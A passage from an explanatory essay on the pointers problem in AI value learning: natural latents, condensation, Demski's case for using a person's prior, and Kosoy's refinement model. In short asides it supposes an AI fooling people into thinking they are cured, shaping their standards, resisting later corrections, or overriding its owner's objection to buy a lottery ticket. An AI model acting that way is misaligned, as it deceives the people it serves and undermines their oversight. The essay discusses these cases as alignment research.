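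The proof doesn't use the assumption that L_H mediates, so Sick is a function of the AI's latent variable even when the laboratories name the strains. This is the most useful part of the result for transferring values, because most things people care about are too coarse to explain everything two observations have in common. Mediation on the person's side adds uniqueness. If both latent variables are natural, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information.

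The argument also gives a way to compute the map. For any value of L_AI, the AI system can predict X₁ and apply f₁ to the prediction. With the definitions in the first view, we could only test a map that someone had already proposed.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose the person wants L_H to be a function of L_AI whatever mediating latent variable the AI system uses. The AI system could use X₁ itself, which mediates because once we know X₁, we learn nothing more about it from X₂. So L_H has to be a function of X₁, and by the same argument a function of X₂, which makes it redundant. Since the set-up already assumes that L_H mediates, it must be a natural latent.

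The converse is a worst-case result, so it doesn't describe every AI model. An AI system that tracks bacteria, for example, isn't using a laboratory report as its latent variable. If a person's variable fails the redundancy condition, it may still be a function of the AI's variables, but we would have to learn something about the AI's model to find out.

### How much error the theorem tolerates

Both theorems have approximate versions. These measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty about L_H that remains after seeing one observable. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that the observables still carry about each other given L_AI. The uncertainty about L_H given L_AI is then at most

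ε_med + 2ε_red

The proof follows the exact one, with one redundancy error for reading L_H off X₁ and another for reading it off X₂.

In the paper's worked example, someone flips a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They flip it 1,000 times, take the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), then repeat this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's median is nearly redundant because the second batch usually has the same median. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, almost all of it from coins that are nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is seriously in doubt only for biases between about 0.47 and 0.53. Those biases make up 6% of the possibilities, and each leaves up to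 one bit of uncertainty.

The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately reduces this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly. An AI model that tracked the bias would therefore almost determine the answer to "does this coin favor heads?", even if it had no variable for that question.

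We can do the same calculation for the patient. Sick has probability 0.28, so there are 0.86 bits of uncertainty about it before any observation. For the table, we assume that the AI's latent variable mediates exactly, that coughs follow the equal-strains version, that the infection lasts throughout the observations, and that each morning's cough is independent of the others given Sick.

| The two observables | Uncertainty about Sick after one observable | Guaranteed limit on uncertainty given the AI's latent variable |
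|---|---|---|
| two perfect blood tests | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| two blood tests, each wrong 1% of the time | 0.075 bits | 0.15 bits |
| coughing on one morning, and on another | 0.52 bits | 1.04 bits |
| coughing during one week, and during the next | 0.045 bits | 0.09 bits |

For single mornings, the limit is higher than the original uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Grouping the mornings into weeks makes the theorem useful. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same approach for dice, because their error limits get worse as the number of separate observables grows. They would treat 1,000 rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each. In all four rows, an AI model that tracks the strains determines Sick exactly, but the limits are for someone who doesn't know that.

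### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observables are independent given the value of that function. Many pairs of observables don't meet these conditions. For example, if two blood tests for the same disease are each wrong 1% of the time, every combination of results is possible, so the only functions of the two results that always agree are constants. The results are still correlated given a constant, so the tests have no exact natural latent.

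*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects natural latents to two older measures of what a pair of variables has in common. Gács and Körner's measure is the most information that a perfectly redundant variable can carry, and Wyner's is the least that a perfect mediator must carry. An exact natural latent can exist only if the two measures are equal. They usually differ, and they always do when the two variables are jointly normal and correlated, but not perfectly. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) gives the example of two people watching a room through cameras in opposite corners. One percent of noise in the video is enough to rule out an exact natural latent, even though "what is in the room" is the obvious candidate.

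In practice, the theory depends on approximation. Good approximate natural latents tend to appear where something stays the same while everything around it gets scrambled. The temperature of a gas is one example. Another is the part of a changing system's state that almost certainly persists for a while as the rest becomes unpredictable. This part is an approximate natural latent between the earlier state and the later one. An infection that lasts for weeks while individual bacteria move around and die has roughly this form.

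A looser definition, the stochastic natural latent, requires only that once we have seen one observable, the other adds little information about the latent variable. This suits quantities like a coin's bias, which no number of flips can determine exactly. The translation theorem works best with the stricter, deterministic version, so it matters whether the existence of a stochastic natural latent implies that of a deterministic one. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one whose total error is at most 1,771 times as large. An earlier proof with a factor of 9 had a fatal flaw.

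Other contributors reduced the factor to 96 and extended the result to any number of observables. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 allows a deterministic error of 0.96 bits, which is more than the total uncertainty about Sick, whereas a factor of 2 would allow only 0.02 bits.

### Choosing the observables

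The theorem applies to a particular pair of observables, and the two agents have to agree on how to divide the world into that pair. Changing the observables can change the natural latent. In the example of the patient's two laboratories, the latent was Sick with one kind of report and the list of strains with another. The same patient's blood pressure, mood and speech each have their own regularities, and probably their own natural latents. The theorem guarantees uniqueness only after someone has chosen the observables, so finding the AI's natural latents is not enough to find what a person values.

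Many things we value also don't easily meet the redundancy condition. If we can read a variable off each observable, then we can't be wrong about it after seeing either one. But the pointers problem is hardest for things we can be wrong about despite what we observe, such as whether a friend who looks happy is happy. A friend can smile without being happy, so the theorem guarantees nothing about happiness when the observables are two smiles.

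An "observable" in the theorem can be any quantity to which both agents assign the same probabilities, even one that nobody sees, such as the friend's state of mind on Monday or on Tuesday. But a state of mind is a latent variable in the human model, so we would first have to know what it corresponds to in the AI model, which is the pointers problem again. The theorem helps most when the observables are raw enough for both models to share but informative enough to reveal what the person cares about. Blood tests are a good example, and a long history of someone's behavior might be another.

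### When the agents' predictions differ

An AI system is useful partly because it predicts better than people do, so exact agreement on the observables is a strong assumption. Small errors in mediation and redundancy weaken the result only slightly, but small disagreements in prediction can weaken it much more, as Wentworth and Lorell showed with a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

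Suppose someone sends a random million-bit message, X₁, and the receiver gets X₂. One agent is almost certain that the channel works and assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to its being broken, in which case X₂ is unrelated noise. The other agent reverses these probabilities. For the first agent, the whole message is an excellent natural latent because it appears at both ends. For the second, X₁ and X₂ are almost independent, so an empty variable is an excellent natural latent. Both errors are below a billionth of a bit. The agents' distributions are only about 50 bits apart by the standard measure, but their latent variables differ by a million bits.

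Some readers questioned whether this is a failure, since it would be strange for agents that hold opposite beliefs with enormous confidence to use the same concepts. One commenter pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each of the two hypotheses and divide its confidence between them.

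These points about how minds work are reasonable, but they don't help much with transferring values. An AI system might well have 50 bits of evidence that its user lacks, and then the theorem would no longer guarantee that the user's variables are functions of the AI's.

Wentworth and Lorell partly repair this problem by constructing a different natural latent, drawing each observable afresh from its distribution given the others. In the message example, the two agents' latent variables still contain very different amounts of information, but the agents agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of the latent variable implies about the messages. The construction also has a general error bound, which loosens as the number of observables grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) provides another partial repair. If a latent variable stays natural as the weights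 in a mixture of distributions change, it is natural for each distribution separately. So a variable that works under several hypotheses about the world should be safer to translate than one that works only under the hypothesis the person currently favors.

### What an intervention can break

Mediation and redundancy are properties of a probability distribution, and the theorem does not cover what happens after an intervention. Suppose that, without treatment, patients have inflamed airways exactly when they are infected, and that the AI's latent variable includes both infection and inflammation. Sick can then be written as a function of either one, and both functions satisfy the theorem's guarantee that a suitable function exists.

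Suppose the AI system can give a drug that stops airway inflammation without killing the bacteria. Patients who take it have an infection but no inflammation, a combination to which both agents had given probability zero. The two functions disagree about these patients, and under one of them the drug counts as a cure. Computing the map by predicting an observable doesn't avoid the problem, because if the observable is a week of coughs, a cough suppressant makes every patient look well.

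This is a serious gap because an AI system would use the map mainly to choose actions. The first view can partly fill this gap. Natural latents narrow down which functions of the AI's variables to consider, and we can then choose between those functions by checking which agree with the person's model under intervention. For instance, the person knows that calming someone's airways doesn't stop them from infecting other people. One commenter on the message example suggested building interventions into the theory by counting two models as close only if they lead to similar actions.

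### Condensation

A person's world model has more than one latent variable. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) addresses a similar question for a whole system of concepts. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible. Putting shared material in its own notebook helps, because a question about fluids and a question about populations can then both use a single notebook on differential equations.

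*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small case. A fair coin chooses between two topics, animals and tools. Each of three words is then one of two options from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Storing each word separately takes two bits per word, so answering a question about the first two words takes four bits. But those two words contain only three bits of information, because they share a topic. If we store the topic once, tagged for all three words, answering a question about any of the words takes exactly as many bits as those words contain. If we tag the topic for only the second and third words, the first word needs its own copy of the topic, and the redundancy returns. The topic is also an exact natural latent, because each word reveals it and the words are independent given it.

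A condensation is perfect if every set of questions takes the minimum amount of information to answer. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables must largely agree. For any set of variables, the concepts that apply to the whole set in one condensation together determine those that do in the other, and vice versa. These include concepts that also apply to variables outside the set. An approximate version of the theorem covers condensations that come close to the minimum.

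*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that any natural latent gives a simple condensation, and that a good condensation gives a weak natural latent for every subset of the observed variables. A weak natural latent can be recovered from the subset even when one of its variables is missing. This weaker condition can fit ordinary objects better, since nobody can recognize a dog from a single atom, but removing one atom doesn't make the dog any harder to recognize. The subset also has an ordinary natural latent if smaller groups of its variables share almost no information beyond what the whole subset shares.

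Condensation also makes it easier to state what a person needs from an AI model, because the variables to be explained don't have to be raw sensor readings. Demski suggests thinking of them as questions of interest, which could include questions about a patient's health. But both agents still have to start from the same questions, and, like the theory of natural latents, condensation doesn't cover interventions. It also doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect.

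Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, gives an example of two good systems whose variables do not match one-to-one. A random walk takes a step up or down at each moment. We can organize its path by recording the position at one time, then at a time within each half, and so on, but there are many reasonable choices of times. If two people choose differently, each of one person's variables is approximately a function of a few of the other's. This would be enough for transferring values, which only requires each human variable to be some function of the AI's variables. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples than those now available.

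Kirchner has also computed condensation scores for features extracted from small language models. One extraction method was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features that are each rarely active. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, its score was 86% of the way from the score for separate storage to the ideal score. A simpler method that finds the main directions of variation scored better than the autoencoder on a task that required remembering which of 50 words came first. These results support using the score to compare methods, but they don't test Eisenstat's main claim, because Kirchner hasn't yet checked whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts.

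### Whether minds converge, and on what

Wentworth and Lorell argue that natural latents should be common in practice as well as easy to translate. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, which makes it useful to a system that can pass along only limited information. It is also the largest variable that is redundant across the observables, which makes it useful to track for a system that must cope with missing or faulty inputs.

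Proponents of this view cite evidence that minds converge. People understand one another, and babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the things a word could mean. Researchers have found interpretable features in neural networks and have merged separately fine-tuned networks into one that works. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that different networks develop similar internal representations.

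This is good evidence that some concepts are shared, but it comes from a narrow range of minds. People have similar brains and live in the same world. Language models learn mostly from human writing, as *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out, so what they learn from is already divided into human concepts. The same essay says that nobody yet knows how far this convergence extends beyond people. That may not matter much for an AI system trained on text, since we need it to share our concepts, whatever the reason. The evidence is weaker for a system that learns mainly from laboratory instruments, such as the one that tracks the patient's bacteria.

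It is also unclear whether the theory covers the concepts that matter most to people. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), an earlier essay by the same author, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using the same few examples, such as gases, dogs and biased coins, and for connecting them to the mathematics too loosely. They rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness. The essay proposes a standard set of test concepts, ranging from a volume of gas and a particular ball to monogamy and consciousness.

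Readers added harder cases. Chairs vary greatly in shape, but one person can sit on any of them. A concept like this depends on what people want to do, and another kind of mind might have no reason to use it. Honesty may be harder still. We don't usually call it dishonest to set a trap for ants, and people hesitate to call a wartime ambush dishonest, although both involve deception. One reader suggested this is because "dishonest" already includes a judgment that the behavior is bad. If so, someone who changes their mind about whether ambushes are bad may also change what they count as dishonest, even if their predictions about ambushes stay the same.

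## Third view: carry over the person's own standards for revising beliefs

The first two views compare the human model and the AI model as they are now, but people expect their own models to change. Abram Demski thinks an AI system should adopt a person's standards for revising beliefs along with their values. He argued against imposing a solution from outside in his response to Wentworth's statement of the pointers problem, because the right way to handle a mismatch between two models depends on what the person would want done about it.

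### Whose probabilities to use

Demski starts from the same ideal agent as Wentworth, one who maximizes expected utility. The usual plan for value learning gets the utility function U from the person and the probabilities from the AI system, so the system picks the action a with the highest

E_AI[U | a]

The person wouldn't rank the options this way. They would use their own probabilities, as they do for every other decision, and would want the system to pick the action with the highest

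E_H[U | the AI does a after observing e]

where e is everything the system has observed. Demski proposed this second rule in *Policy Alignment* (2018). The two rules come apart when the person doesn't trust the AI model. A system that believes the moon is made of blue cheese can have a perfect copy of someone's utility function and still make plans that they have good reason to reject.

Demski argues that the second rule doesn't waste the AI's better predictions, because a person's prior (the probabilities they start from before seeing the evidence) covers AI systems as well as illnesses. The prior includes views about how reliable a system with a certain design and track record would be. If the person trusts the AI model, updating their prior on its forecasts leads them to rely on those forecasts, and a system that uses the person's prior will rely on them too. So giving the AI the person's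 prior as well as their utility function loses nothing, and learning the prior becomes part of alignment.

In the example of the patient with two strains, the original figures give a 0.10 probability of staying sick with drug 1 and 0.20 with drug 2. The AI system then runs some tests and forecasts that drug 1 will fail and drug 2 will work. Let t be the patient's probability, after hearing this, that the forecast is right, and assume that the original figures hold otherwise. The probability of staying sick is then t + 0.10(1 − t) with drug 1 and 0.20(1 − t) with drug 2. At t = 0.9 these are 0.91 and 0.02, so the patient's own beliefs favor drug 2, without needing a variable for strains. They favor drug 1 only if t is below 1/11, or about 9%.

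*Policy Alignment* also gives a reason not to separate probabilities from utilities. People's choices depend on the two in combination, and different pairs can lead to the same choices. Someone who won't pay for a vaccine might think the disease has a 1% chance of striking and a utility of −100, or a 50% chance and a utility of −2. The expected loss is 1 either way. If an AI system keeps the person's utility but uses its own probability of 30%, the expected loss becomes 30 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Combining U(τ(s)) from the first two views with the AI's probabilities therefore requires the system to have separated the person's probabilities and utilities correctly, while Demski's rule needs only their combination. Asking people for their probabilities would settle a case as simple as the vaccine, but they can't state them for most of what they believe.

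### When the person is wrong to distrust the AI

One critic of the proposal imagined an AI system that knows the winning lottery numbers, and argued that it should buy the ticket even if its owner doesn't know it has them and would object. Demski replied that this depends on what the owner thinks of the system's beliefs about lotteries. If the owner considers them reliable, the system buys the ticket under the second rule. If the owner has good reason to think the system is deluded about lotteries, it's hard to see why they should want it to act on those beliefs.

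The critic judges the purchase by how it turns out, and Demski by what the owner could reasonably accept beforehand. The difference matters most when the AI expects a plan to have many good consequences, people expect many bad ones, and there is no time to find out who is right. A value learner goes ahead, while a system that uses people's beliefs holds back, so people lose the benefits if the AI was right and avoid the harm if it was wrong. The critic thought the example showed only that it is hard to optimize a utility function well. Demski partly agreed, but pointed out that any system has to optimize expected utility under some prior, and that people have no reason to trust a prior just because it happens to be accurate.

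In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and Salow (2021) propose that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with their opinions instead of your own. They show that this is equivalent to always expecting the other person's estimates to be more accurate than yours. *Local Trust*, which builds on their work, gives the example of a weather forecaster called Alice. When she says rain has a 75% chance, you think the chance is 70%, but you agree with her other forecasts. Without a forecast, you would put rain at 40%. You should prefer betting with her probabilities to betting with your flat 40%, but you do best by correcting her 75% to 70%.

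In this example, the expected squared error is 0.240 for the flat 40%, about 0.146 for Alice's forecasts and 0.145 for the corrected ones. This fits Demski's claim that using the person's prior loses nothing, since the corrected forecasts are what you get by updating your prior on hers. But these expected errors are calculated from your beliefs about Alice. Someone who wrongly thought her forecasts were random would ignore them and lose nearly all their benefit. So using the person's prior loses nothing by the person's own estimate, though an outsider who knows that the AI is reliable may see a large loss.

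One practical problem with the proposal is that an AI system has to use its own beliefs to estimate the person's prior, which can reintroduce its errors. Demski considers this less dangerous, because a system that knows people would strongly disagree with a plan won't carry it out, however good it thinks the plan is. Another problem is that e may contain data that no human could interpret, and he is less satisfied with his answer to this one. People would then need a simpler description of what the AI is doing with the data, and it is unclear what makes such a description correct.

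### The prior people would endorse

Many readers disliked the idea of an AI system that uses human beliefs, because those beliefs are full of mistakes. Demski replies that he means the prior people would endorse on reflection, not one that someone could extract from their behavior or brains. People have sometimes valued things that turned out not to exist. The AI should learn how they think such discoveries ought to change their values, which may differ from how they usually react.

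In *Learning Normativity*, Demski compares this to learning a language. Native speakers make mistakes but can usually recognize them, and they can state some rules of grammar but not all. No body of text, rulebook or one speaker's judgment completely defines correct usage, yet nearly everyone learns it, and some people end up writing better than their teachers. He wants AI systems to learn to reason the same way, treating each piece of human feedback as evidence that might be wrong. Feedback should also keep its meaning when the system changes its variables. If the system drops "fruit" and "vegetable" as unhelpful categories, it should still retain what it learned from the labels people gave it.

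A system that learns people's standards needs some rule for learning them, and people might not endorse that rule either. Demski suggests learning the rule as well, and the rule for learning that one, and so on, with a single learner handling all the levels. This is still a research goal. One commenter on *Policy Alignment* doubted that there was much to learn. They were so unsure what their own prior should be that they wouldn't want an AI to use any of it uncritically. Demski answered that if a prior includes the expectation that philosophical arguments will change it, then an AI using that prior would look for such arguments. He also admitted that he didn't know whether any fixed prior contains something people should want to lock in.

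### Several problems under one name

Demski later separated several difficulties that people had been discussing as the pointers problem. One is that people don't have the processing power to evaluate everything they value, even in their own terms. Another is that designers need to direct an AI system at human values before they can describe those values. A third is that the same behavior fits many different sets of values, as the vaccine example suggests. A fourth is Wentworth's main concern, that the AI may not have the variables people care about. A system could solve this last problem and still go wrong on the others.

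Demski illustrates this last problem with depression. People often talk about it as one hidden condition that causes the symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose people couldn't hold the detailed picture in mind, and an AI system had that picture but no variable for depression. We wouldn't want the AI to convince people that they were cured, or to fall back on the cruder human model. Wentworth's approach would be to look for the most faithful translation. Demski thinks this is close to right, but that there may be no good translation, and that the approach doesn't explain why the person should accept the best one available.

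He proposes instead that the AI use models that track the things people care about well, according to human beliefs. In the person's own model, the AI's estimate of depression should be strongly correlated with the true level. The AI should not just aim to match the person's estimate, because it could do that by fooling them. A person can believe that someone else tracks depression better than they do. Most of us would believe this of a psychiatrist with training in philosophy and a PhD in research psychology whose new theory of depression had won a Nobel prize and led to better treatments.

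A system that defers to people's standards has an incentive to change those standards. Demski considers a system that always serves people as they are at that moment, so that it gains nothing by changing what they will want later. Its aims would shift whenever theirs did. If it instead served people as they were when they switched it on, it might resist later corrections. Demski thinks the best proposal so far, which he attributes to Stuart Armstrong, is to have the system plan as if it couldn't influence people's values. Even this can produce strange plans. If Sally and Ben are in the same room and equally easy to persuade, a system that treats only Sally as immune to persuasion will expect them to react differently to the same words.

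### A loose model that every hypothesis refines

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, agrees with Demski that the AI needs the person's prior. She adds that the person is also a learner, so their world model is better understood as a prior over many hypotheses, and their utility function has to make sense under each one. She ensures this by keeping one small part of the model fixed.

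The fixed part, which Kosoy calls the ontological model, has a set of states, such as Well and Sick, with a reward for each. The agent never sees the states, only observations such as coughs. For each state and action, a rule gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* calls these credal sets. If the rule gave a single distribution instead, the model would be a partially observable Markov decision process, the formalism de Blanc used for his corridors. An agent that plans with credal sets chooses the action with the best worst case.

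Every hypothesis in the prior has its own states, usually more detailed ones, and a map τ from those states to the states of the ontological model. The hypothesis is a refinement of the ontological model, meaning that its state determines whether the patient is Sick. For any action, its prediction, translated by τ, must agree with the ontological model's rule. Since Kosoy allows hypotheses with exact probabilities, "agree" must mean that the prediction falls within the range the rule permits. The reward for a detailed state s is R(τ(s)), where R is the reward in the ontological model, so the person's values apply under every hypothesis.

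This is close to requiring a causal abstraction with some slack. On the first view, someone has to search for τ once both models exist, whereas here the prior includes only hypotheses that come with a τ. The slack is essential because if the ontological model gave exact probabilities, every hypothesis would have to agree about how Sick behaves, and there would be nothing to learn about it.

The slack also helps with the unequal strains, since no single cough rate for Sick could match both 90% and 30%. Suppose the ontological model allows sick people to cough on anywhere from 20% to 95% of mornings and well people on at most 20%. The map that sets Sick to 1 when either strain is present now passes. The bad map, which sets Sick based on strain 1 alone, still fails because it classifies a patient with only strain 2 as a well person, and that patient coughs on 30% of mornings. If the range for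 well people went up to 35%, the bad map would pass too.

### What a fixed model can rule out

Narrow ranges cause the opposite problem. Suppose the ontological model also includes the belief that any medicine cures a sick person at least 30% of the time. In the world with two strains, drug 1 cures about 64% of sick patients, so the belief is true of that drug on average. But the range has to hold in every state that maps to Sick, and drug 1 never cures a patient who has only strain 2. The true account of the disease therefore doesn't refine any model that includes this belief. The prior gives it zero probability, and no amount of evidence can raise that, so the agent will keep using a model that doesn't fit the world.

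Infra-Bayesianism, the wider theory Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is meant for agents whose hypotheses leave out the true world (AXRP podcast, 2021). A credal set can be right about part of the world while leaving the rest open, so the agent's hypotheses don't need to include a complete description of its surroundings. This makes the problem less severe but doesn't remove it, because the true world must still fall within the limits that the ontological model places on the person's variables.

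Making the limits very wide isn't a complete solution either. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Kosoy gives an example with two hypotheses and two actions. Each action is the right one under one of the hypotheses, but the agent observes the same thing whatever it does, so it can never learn which action to take. An unconstrained variable could end up like this, with a reward attached to a label that doesn't affect anything observable.

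In that earlier work, Kosoy avoided the problem by defining states through their observable consequences. Two situations count as the same state if no course of action could tell them apart. A reward on such states applies under every hypothesis without a map, and she proves that there is always an experiment that is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. But people also value things they cannot test. For example, if an agent's observations stop when it dies, every outcome after its death counts as the same state, so a bodyguard robot couldn't prefer the outcome in which its sacrifice saved someone. Kosoy also left open how to extend a reward stated in only one set of variables. The refinement model handles this by keeping the person's original variables, at the risk that the world doesn't fit them.

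The refinement model doesn't always pick out one map. In the earlier example of inflamed airways, two hypotheses could make identical predictions about everything observed so far, with one mapping Sick to infection and the other to inflammation. If the ontological model's ranges allow both, their relative weights depend on the person's prior, and the data can't change them. Kosoy poses as an open question what we can guarantee about learning when hypotheses are observationally indistinguishable.

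### How the AI could do better than the person

Using the person's prior raises a puzzle. We can infer someone's prior and utility function from their behavior only if they act nearly optimally given both. But then an AI system with the same prior and utility function seems to have no way to improve on their decisions.

Kosoy answers that the AI has different actions and observations available. For example, it can read laboratory instruments that the patient can't. She argues that the greater intelligence we expect of an AI can be treated the same way. If one of the available devices is a programmable computer, running a program is an action and its output is an observation, which in effect gives the AI a richer set of hypotheses than the person has.

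This fits well with Demski's argument. Someone who trusts a learning algorithm more than their own judgment would want the AI to run it and use the result. But this answer depends on that trust and on the assumption that people act nearly optimally. They don't, so someone still has to decide which parts of their behavior reflect a prior they would endorse and which are mistakes.

### Wentworth's reply

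Wentworth disagreed with Demski mainly about whether a general method for finding correspondences exists. He granted that some human variables have no counterpart, but thought a method could report an error in those cases instead of returning a wrong answer. If natural abstractions work as he expects, such errors should be fairly rare, perhaps even for AI systems built with ordinary machine learning. He thought such a method, along with a few other pieces, would probably be good enough for an AI to start from and then improve. He also agreed that a fully satisfactory solution would need the philosophical work Demski has in mind, because there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors.

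The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first seems, because a general method could propose a map and the person's standards could be the test for accepting it. One commenter suggested treating a solution to the pointers problem as a theory of deference, which would specify when a person should defer to the AI model and which map to use when they do. Demski also wanted the system's goal itself to make it fail gracefully when no good translation exists, without an extra safeguard.

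Whether a method can detect its own errors is still disputed. The map that took the value of Sick from the neighbor's body passed every test of agreement under intervention, so those tests alone would not have revealed the error. Extra observations would reveal it. For subtler errors, Wentworth relies on natural abstractions to ensure that few wrong maps look right, but the results on natural latents support this only under fairly strict conditions.

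The other dispute arises even when both sides accept the same map. Suppose the AI correctly translates "well" and has good evidence for drug 2, but the patient gives the AI's forecast only a 5% chance of being right. In Wentworth's original setup, the AI combines the map with its own probabilities and gives drug 2. On Demski's view, it should give drug 1 unless the patient would, on reflection, trust the AI more.

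## Whether people and AI systems have a causal model to map

All three views assume that people have a model of the world that somebody could write down, and most of the definitions assume the AI system has a model too. Neither assumption is obviously true. People don't state their picture of the world as equations, and an AI system might respond well to its inputs without modeling what produces them.

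### What writing down a human model takes

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, list the parts such a model needs. Someone has to choose the variables and divide them into those the model explains and the outside factors it takes as given. Each variable needs a range of possible values, and each explained variable needs an equation. The equations can't be circular. A probability for each setting of the outside factors represents the person's uncertainty, and the utility function assigns a number to each combination of values for all the variables.

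In the patient example, that means two variables with two values each, an equation for each, some outside factors for infections and other causes of coughing, and a utility of −1 whenever Sick is 1. All of these choices are open to dispute. According to Halpern and Piermont, whether something is an outside factor depends on the decision. A central bank should treat interest rates as something it can change, while a company that wants a loan can take them as given. An infection is an outside factor for a patient choosing a drug, but not for someone deciding whether to board a crowded train.

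The range of values a variable needs also depends on the decision. Some philosophers hold that causes and effects should have matching levels of detail, so that an ordinary light switch needs two values and a dimmer needs many. Two values of Sick are enough for deciding whether to stay home, but someone who would accept a mild cold to avoid a risky drug needs more.

The utility function is probably the hardest part to get right. Twenty binary variables have over a million possible assignments, so nobody can specify a utility for each one, and we have to assume some structure, such as a sum over a few variables. If we leave out something the person cares about, checking the model's predictions won't reveal the mistake, because utilities don't affect them.

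Halpern and Piermont also assume that the person is certain of the equations. Someone who half-believes that cough syrup cures illness doesn't fit this assumption directly, but we can add an outside factor for whether syrup works, which determines which of two equations applies.

### Models expanded only when needed

A model of everything a person values would be too large to hold in mind, so Wentworth's idealized agent in *The Pointers Problem* computes variables only when a decision requires them. It stores its model as a programmer writes a function, defining it once and running it only when needed. The agent can keep one general submodel of a human, with variables such as health and happiness, and fill it in for particular people as needed. Mathematically, this is still one ordinary causal model of a very large world.

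Suppose the agent's utility is the sum of everyone's happiness, and it is deciding whether to help a neighbor. The two options differ in only one term of the sum, so the other eight billion cancel when the agent compares them.

The cancellation depends on the utility being a sum. If the agent cares about equality, or mainly about whoever is worst off, the value of helping the neighbor depends on how other people are doing, so the agent has to expand more of the model or at least estimate a summary of it.

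The abstraction map τ therefore can't be a finite list of translations. It has to be a rule that finds any person's happiness in the AI model, including that of people the agent has never thought about. An AI system with large effects would apply the agent's submodel to cases that are new to the agent, such as someone in a coma. The submodel may have no definite answer until the agent thinks about the case, and the answer may depend on how the case comes up.

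### Evidence that people use causal models

Psychologists have found many judgments that fit causal models fairly well. In experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues, people watched billiard balls collide and judged whether one ball caused another to go through a gate. Their answers closely tracked how likely they thought the second ball would have been to miss without the collision. Judging that counterfactual takes some model of how the balls move. Models built like the physics engines in computer games also match people's predictions about what will happen and their inferences about what already has.

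A physics engine needs the exact position, mass, shape and friction of every object, but people probably don't track all of that. In *Learning what matters*, Shin and Gerstenberg tested whether people keep the causally relevant details and lose the rest.

In their first experiment, 482 participants saw pictures of a machine with an object on top and predicted whether the machine was on. The object was a cube or a cylinder, and either dark or light. In most conditions only one of these features mattered. By the fifth round, more than 80% of participants were predicting correctly. After 16 rounds, they had to say which of the four objects they had just seen. Those who were wrong tended to choose an object that shared the relevant feature with the right answer over one that shared only the irrelevant feature. This difference was statistically significant when the last round ended without feedback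 (p = .01), but not quite when participants got feedback (p = .06). It didn't appear when both features mattered, or after only two rounds, when participants had had little chance to learn the rule. Participants who did only two rounds also remembered the object better than those who did 16.

Participants might have remembered pressing "on" and picked an object to match. The second experiment, with 359 people, avoids this problem. Blocks slid down a ramp and stopped at one of four positions, with a finish line between the second and third. The colors of the block and the ramp indicated how much friction each had, but one of the two colors was enough to predict whether the block would cross the line. Participants practiced that prediction, then had to pick the exact stopping position. When the right answer was one of the two positions next to the line, an estimated 90% of errors were on the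 correct side of it. After only four practice rounds the figure was 73%, although the researchers had predicted that so little practice would have no effect.

We would expect these errors if people merge four positions into "crossed" and "didn't cross", just as τ merges three states of infection into Sick. The experiments show which details people keep, but they are weaker evidence about the equations people use, because participants predicted and remembered but never intervened.

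A third group watched nearly the same clips, but with the finish line moved past the third position. When a block stopped at position 2, they wrongly chose position 3 more often than position 1, the reverse of the earlier pattern. So people seem to build a coarse model for each task. A patient may count different conditions as "sick" when deciding whether to stay in bed than when deciding whether to visit an elderly relative. If so, τ needs a human model detailed enough to yield both versions, and the person may never have built one.

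### What people's errors could mean

The main evidence against causal models in people's heads comes from tests of independence. Suppose infection causes coughing only by causing inflammation. Someone who already knows that a patient's airways are inflamed then learns nothing more about the cough from hearing about the infection. In their 2014 review of such studies, Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie found that people treat the infection as relevant anyway. People are also less sensitive than they should be to how strong causal links are and how causes are connected. But when the correct estimate goes up or down, people's estimates usually move the same way, which would be surprising if they had no causal model.

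One explanation is that people are reasoning correctly with a different graph from the one the experimenter gave them. In the example of the patient with unequal strains, strain 1 causes coughs much more often than strain 2. Someone who knows only that the patient is sick should expect a cough tomorrow with probability 0.73. If the patient coughed today, strain 1 becomes more likely, and the estimate should rise to 0.83. If the patient didn't cough today, it should fall to 0.46. In a graph where Sick is the only common cause of today's and tomorrow's coughs, today's cough should not change the estimate. A person who changes it anyway may have noticed that there is more than one way to be sick. Translating into the simple graph would then lose a distinction the person already makes, so τ should translate into a finer human model.

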